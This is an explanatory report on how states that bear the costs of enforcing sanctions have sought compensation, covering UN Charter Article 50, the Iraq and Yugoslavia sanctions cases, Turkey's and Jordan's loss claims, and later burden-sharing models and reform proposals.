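# Compensation for Frontline States That Bear the Costs of Sanctions

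## What sanctions cost neighbours, and what Article 50 promises them

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments place on a state to change its conduct or weaken it. They also cost the states that apply them, especially frontline states, which lose unusually much from enforcing sanctions because they border the target or trade heavily with it. A frontline state can lose export markets, fuel supplies and transit income. If it stops enforcing the sanctions, goods and money pass through its territory and the sanctions become less effective for everyone. Since the 1930s governments have tried to make up these losses in several ways, from paying cash to letting the state go on trading. The same problem could arise under an international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which might cost some states much of what they earn by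 making chips or hosting data centers.

Jordan faced the problem in August 1990. On 6 August, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned most trade and financial dealings with Iraq. On 23 August Jordan's ambassador to the UN, Abdullah Salah, told the committee overseeing the sanctions that "no State should be asked to commit economic suicide." *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the Independent Inquiry Committee's report on the UN's handling of Iraqi oil sales, takes the quotation from a summary record of the meeting, so the wording may not be exact.

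On the day of that meeting, Salah (1990), in *Carta de fecha 23 de agosto de 1990 dirigida al Secretario General*, listed the steps Jordan had taken to carry out the resolution, beginning with a notice to Iraq that Jordan would block the goods Iraq imported through the port of Aqaba. But Jordan's trade with Iraq had grown from $377 million in 1985 to $631 million in 1990, and Iraq by then supplied more than 85 percent of Jordan's crude oil. The government put its direct loss at $1.5 billion a year or more, and wanted to know who would share it.

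### Who has to enforce UN sanctions

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years at a time. Its power to impose sanctions comes from Article 41 of the United Nations Charter, which allows it to decide on measures "not involving the use of armed force" and call on UN members to apply them. These measures may include "complete or partial interruption of economic relations", cutting transport, postal and radio links, and breaking off diplomatic relations.

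Article 25 requires UN members to carry out these decisions. A trade treaty with the target does not exempt a government, because Article 103 ranks Charter obligations above those of any other agreement. Article 48 lets the Council require action from only some members, so it could in principle excuse a vulnerable neighbour. In practice, as Carver and Hulsmann (2000) note in *The Role of Article 50 of the UN Charter*, the Council calls on "all States". Even Switzerland, then outside the UN, applied the sanctions, though it did not accept that Council decisions bound it.

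The UN has no customs service, so each government has to stop the forbidden trade at its own ports, banks and border posts, while the Council supervises from New York. For Iraq, the Council did this through the 661 Committee, named after the resolution that created it. All fifteen Council members sat on the committee, and it decided by consensus, so a single objection could block a decision. In its first years the committee mostly dealt with notices of food shipments and requests for exceptions. It also examined requests for help from states that the sanctions had hurt. It held 247 formal meetings between August 1990 and November 2003.

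Its workload changed with the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN scheme under which Iraq sold oil to buy approved goods. The Council set out the scheme in Resolution 986 of April 1995, Iraq agreed to terms in May 1996, and the first tankers loaded that December. Buyers paid into an escrow account, which a third party holds and releases only for approved purposes. The plan assigned about two thirds of the money to food, medicine and other civilian goods for Iraqis, and most of the rest to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Smaller shares paid for weapons inspections and administration. Iraq sold more than $64.2 billion of oil this way by 2003. The plan set aside nothing for neighbours' losses from the sanctions themselves, although the escrow account was by far the largest pool of money the sanctions created.

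All UN members have the same duty to enforce sanctions, but their costs differ. A distant country that sold little to Iraq could obey Resolution 661 at almost no cost. Jordan received its Iraqi oil by truck and had no other supplier ready. The Secretary-General's 1993 report, *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council*, traced Jordan's vulnerability to its location and economic structure and treated it as "in many respects a unique case". Carver and Hulsmann write more generally that growing economic interdependence makes sanctions more powerful and also increases the risk of loss to "innocent States".

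### What Articles 49 and 50 promise

Two articles of the UN Charter deal with the burden on states that enforce sanctions. Article 49 requires UN members to "join in affording mutual assistance in carrying out the measures" that the Security Council has decided on. It does not specify who should pay, how much, or through what procedure. It covers help with carrying out the measures and does not mention the losses that follow.

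Under Article 50, any state, UN member or not, that faces "special economic problems arising from the carrying out of" sanctions "shall have the right to consult the Security Council" about a solution. The Council must be open to consultation, but the text does not oblige it to find a solution or pay for one.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, touched on payment once, in a 1962 advisory opinion on how members should share the UN's expenses. The United Nations' *Article 50*, a digest of practice under the Charter, reproduces the passage. The Court observed that nobody can foresee the full cost of enforcement measures, so no advance agreement could settle who should bear it. It added that the Security Council "might determine that the overburdened State was entitled to some financial assistance", and that if the UN provided the money, it would count as a UN expense.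 The Charter therefore leaves room for all members to share a neighbour's losses through the UN budget. But the Court qualified its suggestion with "presumably" and was discussing Article 50 only in passing, and a state could not claim the assistance until the Council decided it was entitled to it.

In February 1967 Portugal, which then ruled Mozambique, asked for talks under Article 50 on how the UN would pay "the compensation to which the province of Mozambique has a right". Mozambique borders Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), where the Council had put sanctions on the white minority government. Carver and Hulsmann report Portugal's estimate that Mozambique's ports had lost £10 million by the end of 1966. The Council took no specific action. Malawi's case is more telling than Portugal's, because Portugal had already disputed the validity of an earlier Council resolution on Rhodesia. Also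 in February 1967, Malawi's government mentioned its geographical situation and special economic problems, and offered to consult if the Council thought it appropriate. According to the United Nations report of 1993, the Council took no specific action on that request either.

### The League of Nations had promised more

The Charter's drafters had an earlier model in Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. It required members to cut off all trade and finance with a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Its third paragraph added that members would support one another in these measures "in order to minimise the loss and inconvenience resulting from" them. Members thus promised to spread the losses. The Charter split that promise into two weaker provisions. Article 49 kept the mutual assistance but dropped the reference to loss, and Article 50 recognised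 the loss but offered only consultation.

The League tested its version after Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Fifty members found Italy in breach of the Covenant. Albania, Austria and Hungary abstained, and the history *League of Nations Sanctions* describes all three as either dependent on Italy or ideologically close to its fascist government. In strict theory, they still had to take part. *League Obligations*, a newspaper article of 16 October 1935 on Papers Past, explained that the finding against Italy automatically obliged every other member to join in the sanctions.

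The committee that coordinated the sanctions adopted a declaration of mutual support at its first session. Yugoslavia had the strongest reason to invoke it, because Italy had been one of its largest customers, and it asked League members to buy more of the goods it could no longer sell there. Britain made some trade concessions on farm products, but the League created no common fund, and the help Yugoslavia received fell well short of replacing the market it had given up. Much of its trade moved to Germany, which had left the League. The Covenant explicitly promised that members would share losses, which gave Yugoslavia a stronger case for help than Jordan later had under the Charter. But Yugoslavia had no better way to enforce its claim, and depended on what each government chose to offer.

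### When a state keeps enforcing

A government that is losing money on sanctions, and cannot count on repayment, has to decide whether to go on. A simple inequality captures the choice. The state keeps enforcing if

V + T + pF ≥ L

V is the value to the state of the result its enforcement helps bring about. T is the compensation it receives for enforcing. p is the chance that it is caught if it cheats, and F is the penalty, so pF is the expected penalty for cheating. L is its net loss from enforcing. This equals what the state gives up, including smuggling profits, minus the costs it no longer bears and the income it earns by redirecting its trade. Smuggling profits can be large because goods become scarce and expensive in the target country when other states enforce well.

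A state that enforces the sanctions ends up with V + T − L. A state that cheats avoids the loss L but gives up V and T, and expects to lose pF. Enforcing is at least as good as cheating when V + T − L ≥ −pF, which rearranges to the inequality above.

Suppose enforcement costs a state $1,000 million a year: $800 million in lawful trade that it could not replace, and $200 million in extra profit its traders could make by smuggling. The state values the result at $300 million. It expects a one-in-five chance of being caught and a penalty of $1,000 million, so pF is $200 million. Without compensation, the left side is $500 million against a loss of $1,000 million, and the state has good reason to cheat. A payment of $500 million a year would be just enough to keep it enforcing. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to two in five, pF would rise to $400 million and a payment of $300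 million would be enough, so monitoring can partly replace compensation.

The payment must stop when enforcement stops, because money that arrives either way does not affect a neighbour's choice about whether to enforce. V counts only what depends on the state's own conduct, so a neighbour that badly wants the sanctions to succeed may still have a V near zero if it thinks its conduct won't affect the outcome.

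The United States tried to change two of these terms in August 1990. President George H. W. Bush met King Hussein of Jordan and offered financial help (T) in exchange for compliance. Bush also warned publicly that American ships would intercept trade passing from Jordan to Iraq, which raised the likely cost of cheating. On land, p was much harder to raise. During the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN paid for scores of inspectors at Iraq's main border crossings. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that their mandate covered only goods and oil traded through the Programme, so trucks carrying anything else could pass without inspection.

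### Fairness and incentive

In his 1992 report *An Agenda for Peace*, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali argued that states with special economic problems because of sanctions need a realistic possibility of having their difficulties addressed, as well as a right to consult the Security Council. He said the Council should therefore work out measures with the international financial institutions and other parts of the UN system to shield these states. The 1993 United Nations report restates his two reasons, that this would be "a matter of equity" and that it would encourage states to cooperate with the Council.

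Fairness and incentives both favour compensation, but they can lead to very different sums. On grounds of fairness, the state in the example could ask for the $800 million of lawful trade it lost for a common purpose, but hardly for the $200 million it might have made by smuggling. A donor interested only in keeping the border closed would pay it $500 million. A second state with the same losses that values the result at $900 million will enforce the sanctions unpaid, so the same donor would give it nothing, though its claim in fairness is as strong as the first state's. Other governments may then learn to hold back on enforcement in order to be paid.

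Jordan's leaders used both arguments. Salah's warning of "economic suicide" was about what a state can bear. Crown Prince Hassan argued from fairness in the Los Angeles Times (1991), writing that embargoes "can create lasting wounds on innocent victims" and that the industrialized nations had not adequately recognised this.

Compensation can be a side payment, meaning money, debt relief, trade access or another benefit given to a state for joining or enforcing a measure that costs it something. Donors can also give aid in kind, such as fuel, or help to build new transport routes and staff customs posts. Other forms cost donors little or nothing. With a permitted purchase, the enforcing body or the leading sanctioning state openly lets a dependent state continue some of its trade with the target, which lowers L. Tolerated trade breaks the sanctions, but the enforcers know about it and don't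 stop it, so the neighbour and the target both keep their income.

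## How a neighbour's loss is measured

Within three weeks of the first sanctions on Iraq, Jordan's government estimated the country's loss at $1.5 billion a year or more. A donor considering help would need to know whether that figure covered only income that Jordan could not replace or the whole value of the trade that had stopped. The Secretary-General's 1993 report to the Security Council set out a method for distinguishing the two.

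### The UN method

The United Nations first separates losses caused by complying with sanctions from losses caused by the underlying crisis. The Gulf crisis hurt oil-importing countries whether or not they had traded with Iraq. When the Council imposed sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) in 1992, many of its neighbours were also going through a painful transition to a market economy. If an analyst projects a country's earlier growth forward and counts the whole shortfall as the loss, the estimate will include the effects of all these causes. The UN therefore lists specific losses that result directly from particular measures in a resolution.

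Some costs are still hard to attribute to sanctions. After the sanctions on Iraq, governments reported the cost of bringing their workers home and resettling them, and of sending food to citizens still there. Jordan also reported the cost of services for a huge inflow of refugees. Opinions differed on whether the sanctions or the wider crisis had caused these costs, but there was general agreement that idle oil refineries, abandoned joint ventures and cuts in technical assistance were direct effects of the sanctions.

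The direct losses fall into three groups:

- Trade losses include exports that have no other ready buyer, orders already in production, construction contracts, and income from ports, pipelines and haulage. They also include imports that are hard to find elsewhere.
- Financial losses include the wages that migrant workers sent home, frozen savings, suspended loans and grants, and debts that the target has stopped paying.
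- Sectoral losses come from special links with the target. A Ukrainian shipping company claimed lower receipts on the Danube, for example, and Bulgaria and Romania claimed the cost of sending goods by longer routes.

Lost exports are measured as their value minus the cost of the imported inputs they would have used. If a neighbour's factory sold $100 of furniture to the target and imported $30 of wood and fittings to make it, the neighbour loses $70 of foreign exchange when the sale stops. The loss to its economy may be smaller still, because the workers and machines can make something for the home market.

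When a neighbour can buy an import elsewhere, its loss is only the extra amount it pays. A neighbour that paid $15 for a barrel of oil and now pays $20 has lost $5 per barrel. This rule fails when no substitute is available. Romania had bought electricity from Yugoslavia, and losing a supply like that can stop factories and cost more than the import was worth.

A lost loan or grant from the target counts as the amount the country expected to receive in the period, which may be less than the amount promised. The country also has to subtract any interest and repayments it owed the target but no longer pays. Once it borrows the money from another lender, its loss on the loan is only the extra interest.

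The period an estimate covers matters as much as any of these deductions. A cancelled contract or a frozen bank deposit is a one-off loss, while losses of exports and transit fees recur but shrink as firms find other customers. The United Nations suggested concentrating on the first six to twelve months and updating the figures later. A period that short can miss slow damage. In 1976, a UN mission to Mozambique had counted heavy recurring spending and a burden on long-term development as part of the cost of sanctions on Southern Rhodesia.

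### A worked example

Suppose a neighbour sells the target $600 million of goods a year, buys $400 million of its oil at a discount, and earns $150 million from carrying its goods. The target also owes it $250 million, payable at $50 million a year. War breaks out and the Security Council imposes sanctions. All the trade and debt payments stop, and tourism falls by $100 million. A finance ministry that adds up all these amounts will claim $1,500 million for the first year, while the UN method gives $500 million.

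| Item | Gross claim ($ million) | Net loss in year one ($ million) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 600 | 240 | Goods worth $200 million find other buyers. The rest would have used $160 million of imported inputs. |
| Oil imports | 400 | 100 | The same oil costs $500 million elsewhere. |
| Transit | 150 | 120 | Hauliers save $30 million on imported fuel and parts. |
| Debt | 250 | 40 | Only $50 million was due this year, and the neighbour withholds $10 million that it owed the target. |
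| Tourism | 100 | 0 | The war kept the visitors away. |
| Total | 1,500 | 500 | |

The gap between gross and net losses widens with time. Suppose that in the second year exporters find buyers for half of the remaining exports, and half of the idle trucks are back in use. The net loss falls to $320 million. From the third year, only the losses from higher oil prices and the unpaid debt remain, at $140 million a year. The net loss over five years is $1,240 million. A ministry that claims the same gross trade and tourism losses every year, and the debt once, will claim a total of $6,500 million.

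These figures leave out the smuggling profits that the neighbour also gives up by enforcing.

### Turkey's claim of $27.3 billion

In a note to the 661 Committee on 5 August 1996, Turkey put its losses from the sanctions on Iraq at about $27.3 billion between 1990 and the middle of 1996. Its exports to and imports from Iraq had totalled $2.1 billion in 1987, $2.4 billion in 1988 and $2.1 billion in 1989. Six years of trade at that rate would come to about $13 billion. Turkey claimed roughly double that amount, even though the $13 billion is the full value of the trade, with nothing deducted for the cost of imported inputs or for sales to new customers.

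The claim averaged about $4.5 billion a year, while Iraq's total oil exports were $10.2 billion in 1990 (Jones 2003, *Iraq's Trade with the World*).

Turkey reached its total by adding estimates for various sectors of its economy, and its losses went beyond trade in goods. A May 1991 Christian Science Monitor article, *Turkey's Meager Harvest of Gulf Promises*, listed lost oil revenue, a sharp drop in tourism, lost wages from Turkish workers in the Gulf, and smaller export markets. British diplomatic papers from the crisis also cover transport and building contracts. Turkey's note mentioned an Iraqi debt but did not explain or document it.

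Pipeline fees are the easiest item to check. In August 1990 Turkey shut the pipeline that had carried much of Iraq's exported oil to Turkey's Mediterranean coast. When the pipeline reopened under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the two countries agreed on a fee of about $48 million for 90 days, or $195 million a year. At that rate Turkey lost about $1.2 billion over the six years it was closed. Iraq had exported more oil before the war, so the earlier fees may have been higher, but even tripling them would bring the total to only $3.5 billion. Less than a year after the closure began, the Christian Science Monitor estimated that the closure alone cost Turkey over $2 billion. That figure probably covered several years of fees, or included the oil that Turkey itself had bought from Iraq.

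Middle East Eye's *Turkey seeks $950m damages against Iraq over KRG oil dispute* reports that arbitrators later awarded Turkey more than $500 million for low pipeline capacity and unpaid transport fees going back to the 1990s. They were ruling on what Iraq owed Turkey over the pipeline, so the award does not measure what the sanctions cost.

The UN method can give a rough upper limit on Turkey's losses from trade and pipeline fees. This estimate assumes that half of the pre-war trade of $2.2 billion a year was Turkish exports, that imported inputs made up 30 percent of the exports' value, and that replacement oil cost a fifth more than Iraqi oil. The trade loss is then about $1 billion a year. With pipeline fees, the total over six years is about $7 billion, a quarter of the claim, even if Turkey found no new customers in that time. If all $2.2 billion had been exports, the total would still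 be only about $10 billion.

The remaining $17 billion or more would have to come from haulage, contracting, tourism, debts and general economic damage. For most of these, the loss depends on what Turkish firms would have earned in a peaceful region, which nobody can observe. The war caused part of the fall in tourism and in wages from the Gulf, so the UN method would leave that part out. Turkey also had income to set against its losses. It reported $973 million of exports to Iraq between 1990 and 1995, and trucks brought in Iraqi fuel throughout. The 661 Committee never agreed to a study of the figures, and Turkey's request failed.

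Later estimates of Turkey's losses changed in ways that are hard to explain by trade. In April 1999 the official figure was $35 billion. Xinhua's *Turkey Suffers Heavy Economic Cost* (2000) reported that some economists put the losses at $80–100 billion over ten years, which is about four times the pre-war trade with Iraq each year. Al Bawaba's *US strike against Iraq may cost Turkey $5 billion* (2002) gave "more than $30 billion", less than the official 1999 figure. In 2005 Turkish officials put the total up to 2003 at $50–60 billion. If both official figures are right, Turkey lost at least $15 billion in the four years after April 1999, even though its exporters had already had nine years to find other markets.

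### Why claimants and donors disagree

A government that asks for compensation has good reason to start with a high figure, because donors are likely to bargain it down, the government holds most of the data, and it faces no penalty for exaggeration. In September 1990, seven weeks after the sanctions on Iraq began, ministers from Egypt, Jordan, Turkey and Tunisia each announced a breakdown of their country's losses. MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990) called these the most reliable government figures so far, and noted that the Egyptian and Jordanian totals were much higher than earlier ones. The totals must have been mostly forecasts, since so little time had passed.

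A state may overstate its loss without meaning to. Customs offices record the value of exports, but nobody records the imported inputs that a cancelled order would have used, or the sales that a firm will make elsewhere next year. The gross loss is therefore available at once, while estimating the net loss takes months of work and requires several disputable assumptions.

Donors have the opposite incentive, since each loss they accept adds to the bill and sets a precedent for other states. They can lower the estimate without disputing the trade statistics by attributing more of the loss to the war rather than the sanctions, counting losses over a shorter period, or assuming that exporters find new markets quickly.

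National totals can also hide how badly some people are hurt. Xinhua reported that the sanctions hit Turkey's southeast, next to northern Iraq, especially hard. *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, a 2026 paper on the costs of supporting Ukraine, draws on earlier research to argue that concentrated losses can lead to lobbying, evasion and demands for exemptions. A payment that covers a small average loss may therefore do little to stop smuggling if it doesn't reach the border towns.

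Outside assessors can reduce the bias on both sides. In 1990, the UN Secretary-General sent Jean Ripert to assess Jordan's losses, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank prepared estimates for donors on other countries. All three estimated the effects of the embargo and the wider Middle East crisis together, though the UN later recommended separating them.

### Model estimates of burden-sharing

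Economists have since tried to calculate losses without relying on claims. In *Brothers in Arms*, Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023) studied the sanctions that 36 countries placed on Iran in 2012 and 37 placed on Russia in 2014. They first estimated how much the sanctions cut trade, using data for 2000–2019 and allowing for each country's general trade growth and each pair's usual level of trade. Their coefficients imply that goods exports to Iran fell by about 29 percent and goods imports from Iran by about 46 percent. (The paper's text gives 40.5 and 84 percent, which do not follow from its own formula.) Oil imports from Iran almost stopped.

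They then converted separate estimates for each sector into increases in trade costs, and entered these into a model of the world economy with 65 sectors and 141 countries or regions. The model calculates new prices, wages and trade flows, including trade that moves to other partners. A country's loss is the fall in what its people can afford to consume.

Finally, the economists calculated the transfers that would leave every member of the coalition with the same percentage loss. Leaving aside the effect of the transfers on prices, the rule is roughly

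T = Y × (ℓ − ℓ̄)

where Y is a country's income, ℓ is the share of it lost to sanctions, and ℓ̄ is the share that the coalition as a whole has lost. Countries with a positive T receive money, those with a negative T pay, and the transfers add up to zero. Take a coalition of two. The large member has an income of $1,000 billion and loses 0.01 percent of it, or $100 million. The small one has an income of $50 billion and loses 1 percent, or $500 million. Together they lose 0.057 percent. To equalise the burden, the large member pays the small one $471 million, which leaves the small one with a loss of $29 million.

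| | Iran sanctions, 2012 | Russia sanctions, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss | 1.9% | 1.44% |
| Average loss of a coalition member | 0.023% | 0.12% |
| Transfers needed to equalise losses | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Standard error of that sum | $117 million | $1.8 billion |
| Paid by the United States | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Largest recipients, as a share of GDP | Greece 0.15%, South Korea 0.09%, Turkey 0.02% | Lithuania 0.65%, Estonia 0.38%, Latvia 0.31% |

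The sums are small for a coalition that includes the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but the Russian figure is very uncertain. Its standard error is $1.8 billion, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about $1.4 billion to $8.4 billion.

The Iranian figure is also in doubt because a later source conflicts with it. When *Brothers in arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2024) was published in the journal *Economic Policy*, a university press release, *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions* (2024), put the fund for Iran at only $591 million and the one for Russia at $4.8 billion. But the release also gave combined payments of $4.4 billion for the United States, $770 million for the United Kingdom and $553 million for Canada, which match the 2023 paper. In that paper, the American payment for Iran alone was $1.7 billion, almost three times the release's total for the Iran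 fund. The release probably mixes results from two versions of the paper, so the Iran fund could be between $0.6 billion and $2.9 billion.

The model compares the economy before sanctions with one that has fully adjusted to them, and assumes that workers move freely between industries. It therefore leaves out most of the disruption of the first year, the period the UN method concentrates on. It also omits frozen deposits and unpaid debts. Unlike the UN method, which covers only the states that lose, the model includes gains. Norway gained from the Iran sanctions because it sold more oil at higher prices, and under an equalising scheme it would have to share that gain. Anyone can test the model's assumptions using the code and data in the paper's replication repository, whereas Turkey's claim could never be checked in this way.

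Equalising losses is also a standard of fairness, and the transfers needed to achieve it may do little for enforcement. Most of the money for Russia's neighbours would go to small states such as Latvia and Estonia, whose own sanctions barely hurt Russia. In the model, China's participation would have raised Iran's loss by nearly 75 percent and Russia's by about 22 percent, while costing China 0.03 percent of its welfare or less. A payment to cover that cost would be small, but trade losses are unlikely to be the reason China stayed out.

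In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Hinz compared the costs of sanctions to NATO spending and suggested that a balancing mechanism could make coalitions more durable. The 2023 paper concedes that direct compensation would be hard to institutionalise. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), a theoretical paper on sanctions coalitions, represents that difficulty with a term, β, for how efficiently one member can transfer money to another. At β = 1, nothing is lost in the transfer. If β were 0.5, a donor would give up two dollars for every dollar of benefit to the recipient, and a $2.9 billion fund would cost the donor $5.8 billion. The paper suggests that governments may turn to less efficient substitutes, such as mutual tariff cuts, where direct transfers are not available.

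## How the UN handles Article 50 requests

A government that has estimated its losses from UN sanctions can take the estimate to the Security Council under Article 50. Twenty-one governments did so over the sanctions on Iraq, the most requests the Council had received until then, and together they claimed losses of more than $30 billion. The 661 Committee accepted that all 21 states urgently needed help, but it had no money of its own and no power to make anyone else pay.

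### From letter to appeal

Resolution 661 did not mention Article 50, so the Council had no procedure ready when the first requests arrived in August 1990. On 22 August its members informally asked the 661 Committee to look at them. The committee handled Jordan's request first and separately. On 24 September the Council formalized the arrangement in Resolution 669, which asked the committee to examine requests and recommend action to the Council's president.

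Bulgaria's request shows how the procedure worked for the other 20 states. In October the committee set up a working group, and Bulgaria's was the first case it finished. The group read Bulgaria's written submission, heard its representatives and reviewed information from the UN's economic department. It had one checklist for identifying losses and another for what a recommendation should contain. According to the United Nations report of 1993, the group recognised from the start that it lacked the resources and expertise to analyse each case in detail.

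The group then sent a draft decision to the full committee, where any member could block it. These decisions followed a standard form. The committee praised the applicant for applying the sanctions, recognised its urgent need and mentioned its main losses. It appealed to all states for immediate technical, financial and material help, and invited UN agencies, the World Bank, the IMF and the regional development banks to review their programmes in the country. It asked them all to report what they had done.

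The committee sent its first recommendations to the Council's president on 19 December 1990. The president forwarded them to the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who wrote to the foreign ministers of all states and to the agencies on 23 January 1991. By then the sanctions had been in force for more than five months. The committee finished the remaining cases in March, and a second round of letters went out on 9 April.

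The procedure ended with those letters, and no government had to act on them. The committee could only make recommendations, the Council only passed them on, and the Secretary-General had no fund to draw from. The Council also did not declare any of the 21 states entitled to financial assistance, a possibility the International Court of Justice had raised in 1962.

### What the appeals brought in

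Twenty-five governments replied with details of their aid. The Soviet Union, for example, delivered extra oil to Bulgaria and India to make up for the Iraqi oil they could no longer buy. Other governments reported debt relief, cheap loans for buying commodities, and food aid.

Most of the aid that donors described in their replies went to Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, but of these only Jordan was among the 21 states that had used Article 50. Donors coordinated aid to all three through a separate group, which they set up in September 1990, before the 661 Committee created its working group. Egypt and Turkey therefore got large sums without a formal request, while most of the states that did apply got much less attention.

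The international lenders had more to offer the other applicants. The World Bank committed an additional $1 billion of lending in its 1991 fiscal year. The IMF widened a facility that lends to countries whose export earnings fall suddenly, so that it also covered more expensive oil imports and lost income from pipelines, canals, shipping and construction. By the end of its 1991 financial year, the IMF had promised eight of the 21 states about $5 billion in loans to support economic adjustment programmes, and the states had drawn about three quarters of it. The UN Development Programme, which had far less to spend, set aside up to $4 million for countries hurt by the crisis and called a meeting in December 1991 to discuss further funding. It became clear that donors would not provide any, and the programme closed its Gulf task force in February 1992.

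On 22 March 1991 all 21 states sent the Council a joint memorandum saying that the Secretary-General's appeals "have not evoked responses commensurate with the urgent needs of the affected countries". They asked donors for additional money and the Council for "quick and effective solutions". The Secretary-General briefed the Council twice in April. On 29 April the Council answered with its own "solemn appeal", read out by its president, for states, financial institutions and UN bodies to respond to the committee's recommendations.

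The memorandum came early, when most of the 21 had waited only two months since the first general appeal and the Secretary-General had not yet written on behalf of the last group. But later assessments support the complaint. In July 1991 the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council said that aid had often fallen short of what the affected countries needed. Boutros-Ghali, who succeeded Pérez de Cuéllar, found in 1993 that much of the aid came through existing programmes and did not always involve new money.

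Nobody can say what share of the $30 billion the 21 states recovered. Donors and agencies did not record which aid was meant to cover losses from sanctions, and the $30 billion was the claimants' own estimate, which the working group could not check thoroughly.

### The same procedure for Yugoslavia's neighbours

The Council imposed broad sanctions on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia on 30 May 1992. This time it recalled the right to consult under Article 50 in the resolution's preamble, but it again assigned no body to handle requests. More than ten months passed before Council members asked the Yugoslavia sanctions committee to consider them. The committee set up a working group, which used the 1990 procedure and checklists, and the Council confirmed the arrangement in Resolution 843 of 18 June 1993.

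Seven states in the region applied: Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. Uganda also asked for help because a Yugoslav firm had stopped work on an important road there. By August the committee had adopted recommendations for six of the eight, in much the same words as before, and the Secretary-General again wrote to every foreign minister.

Only eleven governments had answered by November. Antigua and Barbuda, Ecuador, Malawi and Nigeria said they could not afford to help. Hungary, one of the six states the Secretary-General was appealing for, wrote back about its own losses, as did Ecuador and Turkey. The IMF and the World Bank had not yet replied. The response was much weaker than in 1991, when donors wanted to hold together a coalition against Iraq.

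### Proposals to make help more certain

In February 1992, 33 states brought the problem to the Special Committee on the Charter, a UN body that examines governments' proposals on how the Charter should work. Their spokesman called for an automatic mechanism and cited the League of Nations' promise that members would share the losses from sanctions. Over the next two years, governments and UN officials proposed several schemes.

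One proposal was for the UN Secretariat to prepare an economic impact statement before the Security Council took its final decision on sanctions. The Council could then choose measures that spared a vulnerable neighbour, and donors could arrange help before trade stopped. Supporters of a compensation fund also wanted such studies, because dividing the money fairly would require data on each economy from before the sanctions.

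Some governments worried about restricting the Council when it was considering sanctions as an alternative to force. Boutros-Ghali tried to address this concern by suggesting that the studies could stay confidential and would not limit the Council's authority. But a neighbouring state could not use a confidential study to support its claim, so keeping the studies confidential would have helped the Council plan but done little for the state's bargaining position.

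The most ambitious proposal was a trust fund. In March 1993 the Special Committee received two drafts:

- Nineteen states wanted the General Assembly to create a single fund, with rules that both the Assembly and the Council would approve. It would pay cash directly to affected states and also finance technical projects.
- India and Nepal wanted the Council to create a separate fund each time it imposed sanctions, and to run it.

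Both drafts combined voluntary gifts with assessed contributions, the compulsory dues that UN members pay. Some governments proposed using the scale for peacekeeping, under which the Council's permanent members pay extra. They argued that all members benefit from collective security and should share its cost, instead of leaving it to the states that border the target. In one version, the fund would also cover the losses of private companies and individuals.

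The possible size of the bill explains much of the resistance. Even if the 21 states had lost only a third of what they claimed, covering their losses in full would have taken $10 billion, and a member that paid 30 percent of UN dues would have owed $3 billion. Opponents argued that a trust fund could not handle a problem this large and would duplicate the work of the international lenders.

Boutros-Ghali favoured a permanent mechanism for consultation between the Council, the Secretary-General, member states and the lenders. He argued that the appeals of 1991 had failed partly because donors and lenders had not helped to assess the needs they were asked to meet. A standing body could involve them from the beginning and would not have to be set up again for each new set of sanctions. Some governments, however, wanted to stay free to treat each case differently, and the president of the World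 Bank replied that the Bank already had the instruments it needed. Consultation would also have been the cheapest reform for donors, because it would not have obliged them to contribute.

Voluntary funds would avoid the dispute over compulsory dues, give donors one place to send money, and make it easier to see how much had arrived. But they would depend on donors' goodwill, as the Secretary-General's letters did.

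Some governments wanted special credit windows for affected states, or preferential access to existing ones. Credit lines were fast because the lenders already had money, staff and rules for paying it out. But a state has to repay a loan. If a bank lends $100 million at two percentage points below the market rate, the borrower saves $2 million in the first year and still owes the $100 million. Such a loan can carry a government through a shortage of foreign currency, but it compensates for only a small part of a lasting loss. The Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development replied that their founding agreements did not allow them to act directly to shield states from sanctions.

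UN bodies also suggested temporary tariff cuts for the affected states' exports, which would have required a special decision under the world trade rules of the time. Another idea was to give affected states the aid that donors withheld from the target, but this would raise little when the target, like Iraq, had earned its money from oil.

### The objection to automatic payment

Several governments opposed any scheme for automatic compensation. They pointed out that enforcing sanctions is a duty under the Charter and carries no right to compensation. They also warned that the Council could become paralysed if it had to find the money before acting. They preferred to give each state a sympathetic hearing and decide case by case.

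The legal point is correct as a reading of the Charter, but it does not settle whether governments should create a fund by agreement. The warning about paralysis is more serious. Under a compulsory scheme, the permanent members would pay much of the compensation, and any of them could veto sanctions to avoid paying. The 33 states argued the opposite, that reliable help would make badly affected states less resistant to sanctions and so make sanctions work better.

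Under one proposal, the fund would have started operating as soon as the Council imposed sanctions, so it could also have paid neighbours that did not enforce them. The debate was mostly about who should pay and who should qualify, and much less about how to check that recipients enforced the sanctions.

### What governments agreed to

In Resolution 47/120 B of 20 September 1993, the General Assembly invited the Security Council to consider a list of measures, including voluntary funds, additional credit lines, help with exports and investment, and closer consultation with states that sanctions had hurt or were likely to hurt. The list did not include compulsory contributions. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report every year on how the UN was applying Article 50.

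Boutros-Ghali's own recommendations that November were modest. He wanted every Council resolution imposing sanctions to name a body to deal with Article 50 requests. The Council had done this only once, for the air and arms embargo on Libya in 1992, and it had made little difference. Sudan described its losses to the Libya committee without explicitly invoking Article 50 or asking for help, and the Council took no action. Boutros-Ghali noted that member states disagreed about the fund, but added that the Secretary-General could still set one up, after consulting donors and lenders, when sanctions hurt many countries or the needs were great.

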